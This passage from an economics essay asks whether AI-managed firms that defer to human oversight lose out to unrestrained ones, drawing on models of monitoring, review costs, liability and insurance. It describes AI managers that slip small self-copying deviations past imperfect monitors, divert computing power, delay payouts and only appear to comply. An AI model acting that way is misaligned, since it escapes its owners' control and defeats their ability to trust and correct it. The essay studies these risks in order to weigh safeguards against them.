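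Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an extreme version of this problem. Each firm uses one machine, made up of hardware and the AI that controls it. The firm decides how much electricity to give the machine, and the AI divides the output between consumer goods and new machines. Every new machine carries an exact copy of the AI that made it. Hardware lasts for one round of production, so a machine has to make one new machine to replace itself.

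The AIs differ only in a number, h. Each AI makes machines for its first h units of output and consumer goods for the rest. Suppose a machine has enough electricity to produce three units. If h is 1, the AI makes one machine and two units of goods, which is the efficient choice. If a copying error raises h to 1.01, it makes 1.01 machines and 1.99 units of goods. If machines and goods both have a price of 1, the firm earns as much as before, so its owner has no reason to object.

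Ely and Szentes ask whether the efficient arrangement is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few members of a different type cannot spread in the population. Here, stability requires that a small number of machines with another value of h not multiply faster than the normal ones.

If buyers can see h exactly, prices can prevent self-promoting machines, those with h above 1, from spreading. Suppose such a machine has a price of zero. A firm that owns one can't earn anything from the copies it makes, so the firm gives it less electricity and it makes at most one copy. Transparency alone doesn't guarantee such prices, however. The same efficient output is also possible when every machine has the same price, and in that case the self-promoting machines do spread.

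If buyers can't see h at all, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. A machine with h at 1.01 then outgrows normal machines by 1% each generation, so the efficient arrangement is unstable.

### Why small deviations escape detection

The main result concerns the case in between, where buyers get an imperfect reading of how many machines the seller's machine made. The reading is the true number plus a random error of at most a in either direction. Normal machines make one copy each, so they never give a reading above 1 + a. The harshest thing the market can do is scrap all the copies made by any machine with a higher reading. Even then, a machine that makes h copies has a growth factor per generation of at least

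h × G(1 + a − h)

where G gives the probability that the error is below a given value. The first part is the number of copies, and the second is the chance that they escape.

For example, suppose errors can be as large as 0.1, but are most often close to zero and become steadily rarer towards that limit. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives an abnormal reading only if the error is above 0.09, which happens one time in 200.

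| Copies made per generation | Chance of an abnormal reading | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.03 | 4.5% | 0.984 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

The market eliminates machines that make 3% or 5% too many copies, but machines that make 1% too many increase in number. When the excess halves from 1% to 0.5%, the reproductive gain also halves, but the chance of detection falls to a quarter. The gain is proportional to the excess (first-order), while the penalty shrinks faster than the excess (second-order), so the gain is always larger when the excess is small enough.

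Ely and Szentes prove this by calculating how the growth factor changes as h rises. The rate of change is

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

where g is the probability density of the error, or how common errors of each size are. When h is 1, the first term equals 1, because every normal machine escapes. The second term is zero, because errors right at the limit almost never happen. Raising h slightly above 1 must therefore raise the growth factor, however small a is.

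More accurate monitoring greatly slows the takeover but doesn't restore stability. With monitoring errors of up to 0.1, the most successful deviants gain about 0.5% per generation relative to normal machines. If that rate continued, they would take about 445 generations to grow from 10% of the population to half. With errors of up to 0.01, they would take about 44,000. If a generation lasted a day, those times would be about 15 months and 120 years. Ely and Szentes compare equilibria without tracing the path between them, so their theorem doesn't provide such estimates.

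In the only stable equilibrium, people have nothing to consume. Because the supply of electricity is fixed, the number of machines can't grow forever, so each machine must eventually make exactly one replacement. If h is above 1, that happens only when electricity is so scarce that a machine can produce just one unit. It uses that unit to make its replacement, leaving nothing for consumer goods. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets use resources efficiently under ideal conditions.

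### The assumptions behind the result

The proof depends on how measurement errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that the error density is continuous, so it falls to zero at the largest possible error. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would give an abnormal reading 5% of the time. If the market then scrapped the copies, the machine's growth factor would fall to about 0.96 and it would die out. Real measurement errors probably do become rarer as they get larger, so the assumption is reasonable, but the theorem's claim to hold "no matter how precise" the measurement is depends on it.

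Buyers in the model are also unusually trusting. They judge each machine by a single reading and treat any reading that a normal machine could give as proof that the machine is normal. A real owner could average 100 readings from one line of machines. In the example, that average would typically be off by about 0.004, so a regular excess of 0.01 would be fairly easy to notice. Machines with a smaller excess would still escape detection, but they would spread much more slowly.

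Several other assumptions favour the machines. Their copies are perfect, and their owners can't edit the AI. No regulator inspects them, and buyers can't agree as a group to refuse them. People can unplug any machine, but each firm uses this power only to maximise its own profit, which a slightly self-promoting machine doesn't reduce. By contrast, AI agents make every production decision in the farming model of *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026).

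In this model, people choose every machine they use, and self-promotion still spreads. Boudry and Friederich's domestication argument therefore holds only if owners can detect small deviations, or look for them even when profits are normal.

The model supports a claim about AI managers better than one about firms. Every firm in it has one machine and makes zero economic profit, so no firm outgrows another, but a manager design can spread. In a real industry, an AI manager might order slightly more computing power than its firm needs and use the extra to run more copies of itself. For this habit to spread as it does in the model, the copies would have to inherit it, other firms would have to take them on, and the cost would have to stay too small for anyone to care about. The shops and cafés that AI managers run today don't meet these conditions, since the managers can't make new managers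 and people review their spending.

### Human managers who expand too much

Owners have long had a similar problem with human managers. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than they can invest profitably tend to spend the excess on growth, because running a larger company gives them more power and often more pay. His main example was the oil industry, which had plenty of cash after prices rose in the 1970s. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought a manufacturer of electric motors. These ventures outside the industry generally did badly.

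Shares in fast-expanding companies have also done badly on average. In *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008) ranked US companies by one-year growth in total assets and tracked their share returns from 1968 to 2003. After adjusting for risk, they found that the slowest-growing tenth returned an average of 9.1% a year, while the fastest-growing tenth lost 10.4%. Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's *Dissecting Anomalies* (2008) found the effect among small companies but not big ones. AI-run firms are more likely to resemble the small companies at first.

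These figures are strong evidence that rapid expansion often disappoints shareholders, but weaker evidence that it makes companies smaller. Investors excited by a company's growth may have paid too much for its shares, which would then do badly even if the company kept its new factories and customers. A manager that values size more than returns could therefore gain market share while the company's owners lose money.

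Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, found that when US companies announced acquisitions between 1998 and 2001, their shareholders lost 12 cents for every dollar spent, or $240 billion in total. In the 1980s the loss was 1.6 cents per dollar. A few disastrous purchases by very highly valued companies explain the 1998–2001 loss, and without them the buyers' shareholders would have gained.

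If each loss matched a real loss of capital, an unrestrained firm in the invented market would have to spend a third of its capital on acquisitions every year, at the loss rate of 1998 to 2001, before it lost its growth advantage of four percentage points. At the 1980s rate, the same spending would reduce that advantage by only about half a point. A firm that pays with new shares can also overpay and still end up controlling more capital. If it issued shares worth 100 units for a rival worth 88, its existing shareholders would be poorer, but its manager's business would be 88 units larger.

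Owners can limit this by taking money out. In *Profits Without Prosperity*, William Lazonick (2014) found that 449 large US companies spent 54% of their earnings from 2003 to 2012 on buying back their own shares and 37% on dividends, which left 9% to reinvest. A firm in the invented market that earned 14% and kept 9% of it would grow by less than 1.3% a year, unless it borrowed or sold new shares. Lazonick thinks these companies invested too little, and his sample leaves out companies that failed, because he only included those listed throughout the period. But the figures show that large companies can pay out nearly all their profit for a decade and survive.

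Shareholders often demand such payouts because they don't trust managers to spend the money well, and they would have the same reason to demand them from AI managers. A firm that pays out 91% of its earnings can't expand much, however acquisitive its manager is. But payouts limit expansion only if owners can enforce them. An AI manager that controlled the bank account could delay payouts or describe surplus computing power as essential, and the owner might not know enough about the business to disagree.

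## Testing whether deferring to human oversight is a handicap

Owners can enforce payouts if they can read the accounts, overrule the manager and replace it. But the firm then has to pay reviewers and wait for their answers, and the reviewers will sometimes refuse profitable plans.

But oversight also catches errors, such as the illegal onion contract that Claudius nearly agreed to. It gets a firm things that an AI manager can't easily get alone, such as the lease that Andon Labs signed for Luna's shop. A bank may be more willing to lend to a firm if a person can step in when the manager goes wrong. People can also repair the firm after a breakdown. In some industries, the law may require oversight however much it handicaps the firm.

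### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an AI manager makes 1,000 purchases a month, and 2% of them are mistakes that cost $500 each. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour spends ten minutes on each purchase, which costs $5, and catches 60% of the mistakes. Each review saves an average of $6 (0.02 × 0.6 × $500). But the reviewer also wrongly rejects 1% of the good purchases, each worth $20 in profit, which costs about 20 cents per review. After both costs, the firm gains about 80 cents per review, or about $800 a month.

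In general, a review pays for itself when

e × d × L > c + (1 − e) × v × G

where e is the manager's error rate, d is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, L is the cost of an error, c is the cost of the review (including any delay), v is the share of good decisions that the reviewer rejects, and G is the profit from a good decision.

With a 2% error rate, reviews in this example pay for themselves if a mistake costs more than about $430. If the manager's error rate falls to 0.1%, the break-even point rises to about $8,700. Checking every $30 refund would waste money, but checking a lease or a $50,000 order would still be worthwhile.

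In the invented market, oversight would have to use up 4 of every 14 units of profit to explain the whole difference in growth. For a shop with $100,000 of capital, that is $4,000 a year, or about two and a half hours of review a week at $30 an hour. A small shop could easily spend that much. A firm with $10 million of capital would have to spend $400,000 a year on oversight, beyond whatever the oversight saved, to fall behind at the same rate.

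### The case for removing people

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument that autonomous systems will outcompete ones that leave decisions to people. It responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that people could get most of the benefits of AI from "tools". A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, while an agent AI carries the action out. Branwen argues that agents will earn more, partly because waiting for a person slows tools down.

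Faster AI managers give owners a stronger reason to stop reviewing decisions, because human review takes up a larger share of the total time. This follows from Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps come to dominate the total time. Suppose a manager takes nine hours to prepare a decision and a person takes one hour to approve it. Removing the person makes the process only 11% faster. If the manager becomes 100 times faster, it prepares the decision in about five minutes, and removing the person makes the process about 12 times faster.

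However, other parts of a business can be slower than human approval. If a shop's supplier takes three days to deliver, an hour's wait for approval adds little more than 1% to the total time. Branwen's own example is high-frequency trading, where no other step is slow enough to mask the time that human review takes. Branwen finds it unsurprising that the trading firm Knight Capital couldn't stop its faulty software quickly, because no firm in that business could use many human checks and stay profitable. But working without those checks was expensive too, since Knight lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 and needed a rescue from outside investors.

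Reviewers may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first they chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mainly picked among the program's suggestions. According to Branwen, by about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, were deciding more of the games. Branwen also argues that agents learn faster because they can choose which actions to try and which data to collect. A manager that needs approval for every price experiment will run fewer of them.

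AI companies seem to be moving in the direction Branwen expected. The page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says the companies are trying to make their models more agentic because users want this and it makes business sense. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

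Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to the whole economy. They expect strict human oversight to put firms at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. A firm can copy AI labour much faster than it can train reviewers, so if each new shop needs as much human review as the last, a restrained chain will find it harder to expand than an unrestrained one. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms to spend less on people's skills in a task once they think AI will take it over, which would leave fewer people able to check the AI's work.

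These arguments are about incentives, and neither work measures how much oversight reduces a firm's growth. They are also strongest when a person must approve every decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes less demanding arrangements, in which a person monitors the system and intervenes only in exceptional cases, or sets its objectives and reviews its overall results. An owner who can stop an AI manager at any time but seldom does so adds almost no delay.

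### Whether reviewers improve decisions

The purchasing example assumes that reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, which may be optimistic. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made predictions with or without an algorithm's recommendations. Those who saw the recommendations did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone, so an owner with that algorithm would have got better predictions by leaving people out.

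Part of the trouble may be that people see the AI's answer before they form their own. In an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, people anchored on an algorithm's score, and it didn't make them more accurate. The same work mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent human and AI judgements is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. A firm could therefore ask its reviewer to judge an important plan before seeing the manager's recommendation.

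*Man and machine* cites 2025 research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. The employee who knew about the onion law helped Claudius in the same way. But an owner would have to find out which reviewers have such knowledge, because the other judges did worse than the algorithm.

AI can also make review cheaper. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewers of debt cases that courts may decide without hearing from the defendant. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by more than a quarter. If a similar tool improved the purchasing reviewer's catch rate and speed by as much, the break-even cost of a mistake would fall from about $430 to about $300. The benefit would be smaller if the assistant ran on the same model as the manager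 and missed the same errors.

Most of this evidence comes from courts and medicine, and much of it concerns algorithms far simpler than an AI manager. A person may do little to improve a strong 2026 model's routine pricing decisions. But the mistakes AI managers make today are often obvious. For example, anyone who had worked in a café could have told Mona not to order 6,000 napkins.

### Asking only at risky moments

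Checking a random sample of decisions does limited good. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates shopping agents that a platform and its sellers learn to exploit. The harm fell by 9% when people ignored the agent's recommendation 10% of the time and chose the best product themselves, and by 59% when they did so half the time. Real reviewers would probably reduce the harm less, because they wouldn't always find the best product.

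Oversight is more efficient if the riskiest decisions reach people. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, makes this point about the rules that send outputs to reviewers, though it didn't test the reviewers themselves. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) examine whether an AI agent can learn when to ask for oversight. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while an overseer either trusts it or checks. The overseer can change the action only if the agent has asked. Both receive the same reward, which falls if something unsafe happens and falls slightly each time the agent asks or the overseer checks.

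In the researchers' simplest test, an agent learned a route across a grid, and they then put lava in its way. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, so it could only choose randomly among safe moves. After training, the agent asked for help on about 28% of steps and never entered the lava. An overseer can therefore be useful even if it is less capable than the manager, as long as it can recognise danger.

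The researchers also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the "human", on 144 scenarios involving tools such as email and payment services. In one scenario, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without saying what to trade or how much. On scenarios held back from training, the agent asked the "human" at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones. If 50 of the 1,000 monthly purchases were risky, a manager that asked at these rates would refer about 87 purchases to a person. Review would cost $435 a month, compared with $5,000 for reviewing every purchase, and the person would still check nearly all the risky ones.

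This is good evidence that constant approval isn't the only way to keep oversight, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had labelled the risky points and penalised unsafe actions during training, whereas a firm might not discover a risk until it had lost money. The overseer never got tired or bored. The agent also wasn't rewarded for profit, which could have conflicted with safety. Overman and Bayati prove that when both sides share a reward, an agent can't gain from acting alone at the human's expense, but that result wouldn't protect an owner whose manager was rewarded only for sales.

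### Following the same growth strategy

A manager that defers to its owner might be able to grow as fast as one that doesn't. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers the premise that people can copy any strategy an uncontrolled AI could use to gain influence. If they can, a group of people with resources similar to the AI's could gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use for whatever they want.

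In the invented market, owners of the restrained firms could divide their 90 units of capital into nine groups of 10. They would tell the managers of each group to follow the unrestrained firms' growth strategy but leave the owners in control. If the strategy works equally well for everyone, the nine groups and the unrestrained firms all grow at 14%, and the unrestrained share stays at 10%. The restrained managers can reinvest, experiment and expand as fast as their rivals, because deferring to an owner doesn't by itself limit any of this.

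Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail. The most basic is that nobody may know how to build a highly capable AI that reliably serves its owner, in which case uncontrolled AI would be better at planning. An uncontrolled AI might also threaten to kill people, who might have no equivalent threat because the AI is less fragile than they are. In the comments, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to an uncontrolled AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. People may also care less about the long term than the AI does, which Christiano thinks could give the AI a one-time advantage but wouldn't change the basic dynamics. This impatience is the exception most relevant to shops and software firms, because owners may prefer to spend their profits.

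The programmer Wei Dai replied that deferring to people is in fundamental tension with competing successfully. He argued that people make mistakes, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answered that he meant deference to a broad request to make the owner money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits, rather than to an order such as "Start a car company". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower deference, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday, and suspected him of using the narrow sense to argue for safety and the broad sense to argue for competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow methods were steps in training, and that the AI people eventually used would know as much as its rivals about which resources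 are worth having.

Both are right about different kinds of oversight. A firm whose AI manager may choose any lawful plan, as long as the owner can stop the manager, should grow about as fast as one whose manager is unrestrained. If the owner has to understand and approve each plan, the manager can't use strategies that are too complicated to explain. But an owner who doesn't understand the plan may not know when to stop the manager, so the kind of deference that slows growth least also gives the least protection.

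### Firms that fail together

If strategy-stealing works, deference is not a handicap. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe conditions in which it could be an advantage. In their model, copies of an AI that share a model and infrastructure form a lineage. Each copy either spends some of its resources on a service to people or uses them all to make more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a fault in the shared model, hits the whole lineage. People then repair some of the copies, favouring those that served them, so service acts as insurance against such shocks.

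The model is about copies of an AI rather than firms, and serving people is broader than deferring to an owner. But AI-run firms that rent the same AI could also fail together. Suppose this happens to every firm in the invented market in 5% of years, and that banks and engineers help the restrained firms first because they can inspect those firms' records and overrule their managers. Suppose also that restrained firms end such a year with 90% of their capital, and unrestrained firms with 40%.

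| | Unrestrained firms | Restrained firms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in an ordinary year | 14% | 10% |
| Change in a failure year | −60% | −10% |
| Simple average growth | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Long-run compounded growth | 8.2% | 8.9% |

As with the gambling managers, each group would grow at the simple average rate if its firms failed independently, and the unrestrained firms would then gain share. When all the firms fail in the same year, no successful firms are left to make up the loss. Each group's capital after many years is its starting capital multiplied by one growth factor for each year. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so long-run growth depends on

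p × log(growth factor in a failure year) + (1 − p) × log(growth factor in an ordinary year)

where p is the chance of a failure in any year. This measure penalises large losses heavily, and a growth factor of zero would wipe out a group however well it did in other years. Here, restrained firms win in the long run despite having the lower simple average.

The benefit of oversight may take a long time to appear. The chance of 20 years without a common failure is about 36%, and in that time an unrestrained firm would grow to about twice the size of a restrained one that started out equally large. Owners who compared the two could reasonably decide that oversight was a waste of money and drop it just before a failure in which it would have been useful.

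### Accurate help and the ability to recover alone

The advantage in Lo and Zhao's model depends on how accurately people direct their help and how well a lineage recovers without it. When people give help only after failures, the share of copies performing the service that maximises long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (a/h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and never more than 1. Here p is the chance of a common shock in one cycle of training and use, and c is the share of resources that the service costs. The accuracy s is the chance that a copy performing the service gets help, and a copy that doesn't perform it gets help with probability 1 − s. The ratio a/h compares how much the lineage can recover alone with how much people can restore.

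The term p/c is the value of service as insurance, which rises when shocks are common and service takes few resources. The next term is the loss from people helping copies that didn't serve them, and the last is the loss from the lineage's ability to recover alone. Lo and Zhao give an example with a 2% chance of a shock and a service that takes 10% of resources. The table uses their formula to show how the result depends on accuracy.

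| Accuracy of help | Share of copies serving people if the lineage can't recover alone | Self-recovery, relative to human help, that ends the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 8% | 0.06 |
| 85% | 0% | No advantage at any level |

The accuracy threshold is about 85.5%. Below it, service is never a net benefit, even for a lineage that depends entirely on people. Even with perfect accuracy, service stops being a net benefit once the lineage can recover about a fifth as well alone as with human help.

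These thresholds assume that copies act independently, so one lineage can contain both copies that serve people and copies that don't. Lo and Zhao also consider copies that all act alike, which is probably closer to a chain of shops with one manager and one set of instructions. Serving people is then an advantage only if a lineage in which every copy serves does better than one in which none do. With the same numbers and perfect accuracy, the self-recovery limit falls from 0.20 to about 0.006, so even a slight ability to recover alone removes the advantage of serving people.

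The invented market is less demanding, because restraint there lowers the annual growth factor by only 3.5% (from 1.14 to 1.10). Restrained firms need to keep about twice as much of their capital in a failure year as unrestrained firms do if failures come every 20 years on average, and almost six times as much if failures come every 50 years.

Differences that large are plausible if people can choose which firms to repair, but often they can't. If the supplier fixes the shared model, every firm that rents it recovers at the same time, whether or not its manager defers to human oversight. Lenders, insurers and staff are more likely to help selectively, because they deal with individual firms. Finding out which firms deserve help also takes effort, and Lo and Zhao show that people may stop making that effort if those who don't make it benefit equally.

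Firms can also prepare to recover alone, for example by keeping cash and a contract with a second supplier of AI models. In the model, a lineage can spend resources either on serving people or on its own recovery. Once spending on recovery protects it more per unit, the growth-maximising lineage stops serving people altogether. Unrestrained firms could therefore remove much of their disadvantage with precautions that a sensible owner would take anyway.

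Nobody has suitable records of common AI failures, so Lo and Zhao don't estimate how likely any of this is. They tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values for lineages that couldn't recover alone. Selection favoured some service to people in only about 8% of them. It favoured enough service for humans to survive in 2.4%, but this rose to 36% when, in ordinary times, people also gave rewards worth a fifth of a copy's normal output. So deference that brings cheaper loans or better contracts every year is more likely to survive competition than deference that helps only after a disaster.

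### Real and apparent deference

People can also penalise managers they judge to be unrestrained. In Lo and Zhao's model, a stronger penalty isn't always better, because people sometimes misjudge which AI systems are complying. In their example, people misjudge 10% of the time, and real compliance uses 10% of resources. If the penalty removes less than about 12% of a lineage's growth factor, AI systems that ignore people grow faster than those that comply. If it removes more than about 56%, systems that really comply grow more slowly than those that only appear to comply or that operate outside human control, because compliant systems are sometimes penalised by mistake.

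More accurate judgement helps with this problem. If people were wrong 5% of the time instead of 10%, real compliance would win even under the maximum penalty. But accurate judgement requires people who can still evaluate an AI manager's work without relying on the manager. Lo and Zhao find that selection among people preserves less of this independent ability when AI failures are rarer, since maintaining it is a burden every year. A firm whose AI manager has gone ten years without a serious mistake would find it hard to justify paying someone who could run the business without the AI.

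## Weighing reputation, liability and prices as checks

A firm that pays nobody to check its AI manager still deals with people who have their own reasons to watch the manager. Customers who feel cheated buy elsewhere, and lenders who distrust the manager charge more or refuse to lend. Courts can make the firm pay damages, and insurers raise its premiums if they expect more costly claims. Prices can also act as a check, because a manager that diverts computing power from the business gives up the income it would have earned there.

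Reputation and liability mainly deter managers from cheating or causing accidents, and do little to limit a manager that expands lawfully and treats everyone honestly. The cost of wasted resources discourages hoarding, but it doesn't deter lying to customers, which need not waste any.

### How often someone has to catch a cheat

In the invented market, firms whose managers are free to cheat grow 14% a year and restrained firms grow 10%. Suppose that each year customers, journalists or regulators catch a cheating firm with probability p, and that the firm loses half its capital when caught.

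If there are many such firms and their bad luck is independent, a fraction p of them loses half its capital every year. The unrestrained firms as a group then grow by a factor of

1.14 × (1 − p/2)

The advantage disappears when 1.14(1 − p/2) = 1.10, which gives a p of about 7.0%. At that rate, each firm loses half its capital about once every 14 years.

If the firms all rent the same model, one scandal may hit them together, and the comparison then depends on compounded growth. In a scandal year the group's capital changes by a factor of 1.14 × 0.5 = 0.57, and the advantage disappears when

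p × ln(0.57) + (1 − p) × ln(1.14) = ln(1.10)

This simplifies to p = ln(1.14/1.10) / ln 2, or about 5.2%, which is one scandal every 19 years.

The result depends just as much on the size of the loss.

| Share of capital lost | Break-even p, firms caught independently | Break-even p, all caught together |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 35% | 34% |
| 25% | 14% | 12% |
| 50% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
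| 90% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

A check can slow the unrestrained firms even if it doesn't reverse their advantage. If p is 4% and firms are caught independently, each losing half its capital, the unrestrained firms grow at 11.7% and take about 142 years to reach half the market, instead of 62. But the table assumes that nobody punishes restrained firms by mistake. If 1% of them also lose half their capital each year because of false accusations, the break-even value of p for firms caught independently rises from 7.0% to about 8.0%.

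### What companies lose when regulators catch them

The best measurements of reputational loss come from share prices. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) covers British companies penalised by the financial regulator or the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities then normally said nothing until they had finished a case and set the penalty, so investors learned everything on one day. Of 341 announcements, the sample includes the 40 that involved listed companies, stated the full penalty and showed no sign of an earlier leak.

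When the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, the company's shares fell an average of 2.6% over three days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. When it had harmed outsiders, for example by letting clients launder money, the shares rose 0.2%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Fines averaged 0.15% of a company's value. Across all 40 cases, the loss of reputation was nearly nine times as large as the fines.

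Even with losses of nine times the fine, the total is far below the 50% in the break-even example. A firm that lost 2.6% of its capital every year would still grow at about 11%, faster than its restrained rivals. However, these companies were very large, with an average market value of more than £23 billion, and a scandal in one department may not affect the rest of the business. An AI-run shop has one manager for everything, so a customer who learns that it lies about refunds has reason to doubt its prices and product descriptions too. Its loss could therefore be proportionately much larger.

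American evidence also suggests that lost business costs firms more than fines do. According to the University of Washington, Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues examined 585 companies that US authorities had disciplined for misstating their finances. Legal penalties were a small part of the total cost, most of which came from customers leaving and lenders or investors demanding better terms.

The chance of detection is harder to measure, because nobody can count the frauds that stay hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate it using the collapse of the auditing firm Arthur Andersen, which brought extra scrutiny to its former clients and exposed frauds that might have stayed secret. They estimate that only a third of corporate frauds normally come to light, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

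If a typical fraud lasts three years, a one-third chance of detection is equivalent to about 12.6% a year. At that rate, misconduct in the invented market stops being profitable if detection costs the firm about 28% of its capital, more than ten times the average fall in the British study. For large listed companies, then, the small size of the loss seems to weaken the check more than the low chance of detection does. Small AI-run firms may have the opposite problem, because they have more to lose in proportion to their size but no analysts or financial journalists following them.

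A more serious problem than either is that firms face no measurable penalty for harming outsiders, who have no business to take elsewhere. Armour and his co-authors argue in a VoxEU column that regulators should therefore penalise this kind of harm much more heavily.

### When accidents cost the firm that causes them

Liability can also make firms more careful before anything goes wrong. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes gives customers bad legal advice or offends them, and each accident costs the agency money through penalties or lost reputation. An agency can reduce accidents by paying for extra safety training. If the agencies do at least some of this training themselves, the total behind each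 agency's chatbot is

k = (β × b × A / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b measures how much accidents cost a firm that has done too little training, λ is the price of training data, and β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as data is added. A is the effect of a firm's costs on its profit, which depends on competition.

Tsoy finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but the industry as a whole has no more customers than before. In this model, competition gives each firm an extra reason to be careful, contrary to what the claim about AI-run firms would suggest.

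More competition doesn't always bring more safety. Suppose β is 1 and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and identical. With two firms, each invests about 15% more than the level that would maximise joint profit. With ten, each invests twice the level that would maximise their joint profit, but that level is so much lower that each firm spends about a third less than it would with two. The level falls because each firm in a crowded market has less profit to protect. The developer may also invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't reflect the full benefit of a safer model to its customers. This would affect every AI-run firm that rents its model.

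The result covers minor, frequent errors that more training data would reduce, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike and that the new technology drives none of them out of business, so the model describes how careful firms are but not which of them grow.

It also depends on accidents being expensive for the firm that causes them. If b is zero, the formula gives zero. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, concentrate on this case. Their firms decide how much effort to put into verification, meaning checks on what AI agents have done. A firm pays all the costs of its checks but only a fraction, θ, of the harm that unchecked work does to society. It keeps checking until

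cost of one more check = θ × harm that the check would prevent

If the cost of each further check rises in proportion to the number already done, and each prevents the same amount of harm, the number of checks a firm does is proportional to θ, the share of the harm it pays for. A firm that pays for a tenth of the harm does a tenth of the checks that would be best for society. Catalini and colleagues expect θ to be close to zero where harm is delayed or spread thinly over many people, or where enforcement is weak. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work then choose the cheaper kind, and careful firms lose business.

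The paper only sketches this argument and leaves a full treatment for a later version. But the argument is consistent with Tsoy's model, in which firms also stop investing as accidents cost them less. The owner already pays nearly the full cost of mistakes that mainly hurt the firm, such as Mona's order of 6,000 napkins, and has good reason to check for them. But the owner may pay nothing for a misleading product description that costs each of 10,000 customers a dollar.

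Accidents that spread to other firms also weaken a firm's incentive to be careful. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, the blogger quevivasbien gives an example with two AI developers. Each can triple its payoff by taking a risk that has a 50% chance of leaving both with nothing. If both play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the risk, it gets 1.5 on average and the other gets 0.5. If both take it, each gets 0.75 on average. Each developer does better by taking the risk whatever the other does, but when both take it, both end up worse off than if they had played safe. The numbers are arbitrary, but the example shows why a firm's fear of its own losses may not be enough. In Tsoy's model, a careful firm avoids the losses from its own accidents, but here it still suffers from its rival's.

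### Insurance as a yearly price on risk

Insurance could make liability more effective by replacing a rare, large loss with a yearly premium. In the break-even example, a 7% yearly chance of losing half its capital costs a firm an average of 3.5% of its capital a year. If an insurer charged exactly that, the firm's growth would fall from 14% to 10%. Its owner would see the cost of an unrestrained manager in the first year's accounts, rather than after a scandal that takes 14 years on average to arrive.

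This works only if the insurer can tell which managers are restrained. If it can't and charges every firm in the invented market the same rate, the premium is about 0.35% of capital, because only a tenth of the capital is in unrestrained firms. The restrained firms then pay for most of the other firms' misconduct, and the gap in growth stays at about four percentage points. Insurers may also refuse to cover deliberate fraud, which would leave the firm with the whole risk and its owner without a yearly premium to notice it by.

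Catalini and colleagues expect a market they call "Liability-as-a-Service", in which companies sell AI work with a promise to pay if it goes wrong. Since almost anyone could supply the work itself, sellers would compete on their ability to judge and carry risk. They would need plenty of capital and reliable records of how earlier work turned out. Catalini and colleagues think the best human experts may gather in a few large underwriters (firms that take on risk for a fee), while the rest of the market makes do with unchecked automation.

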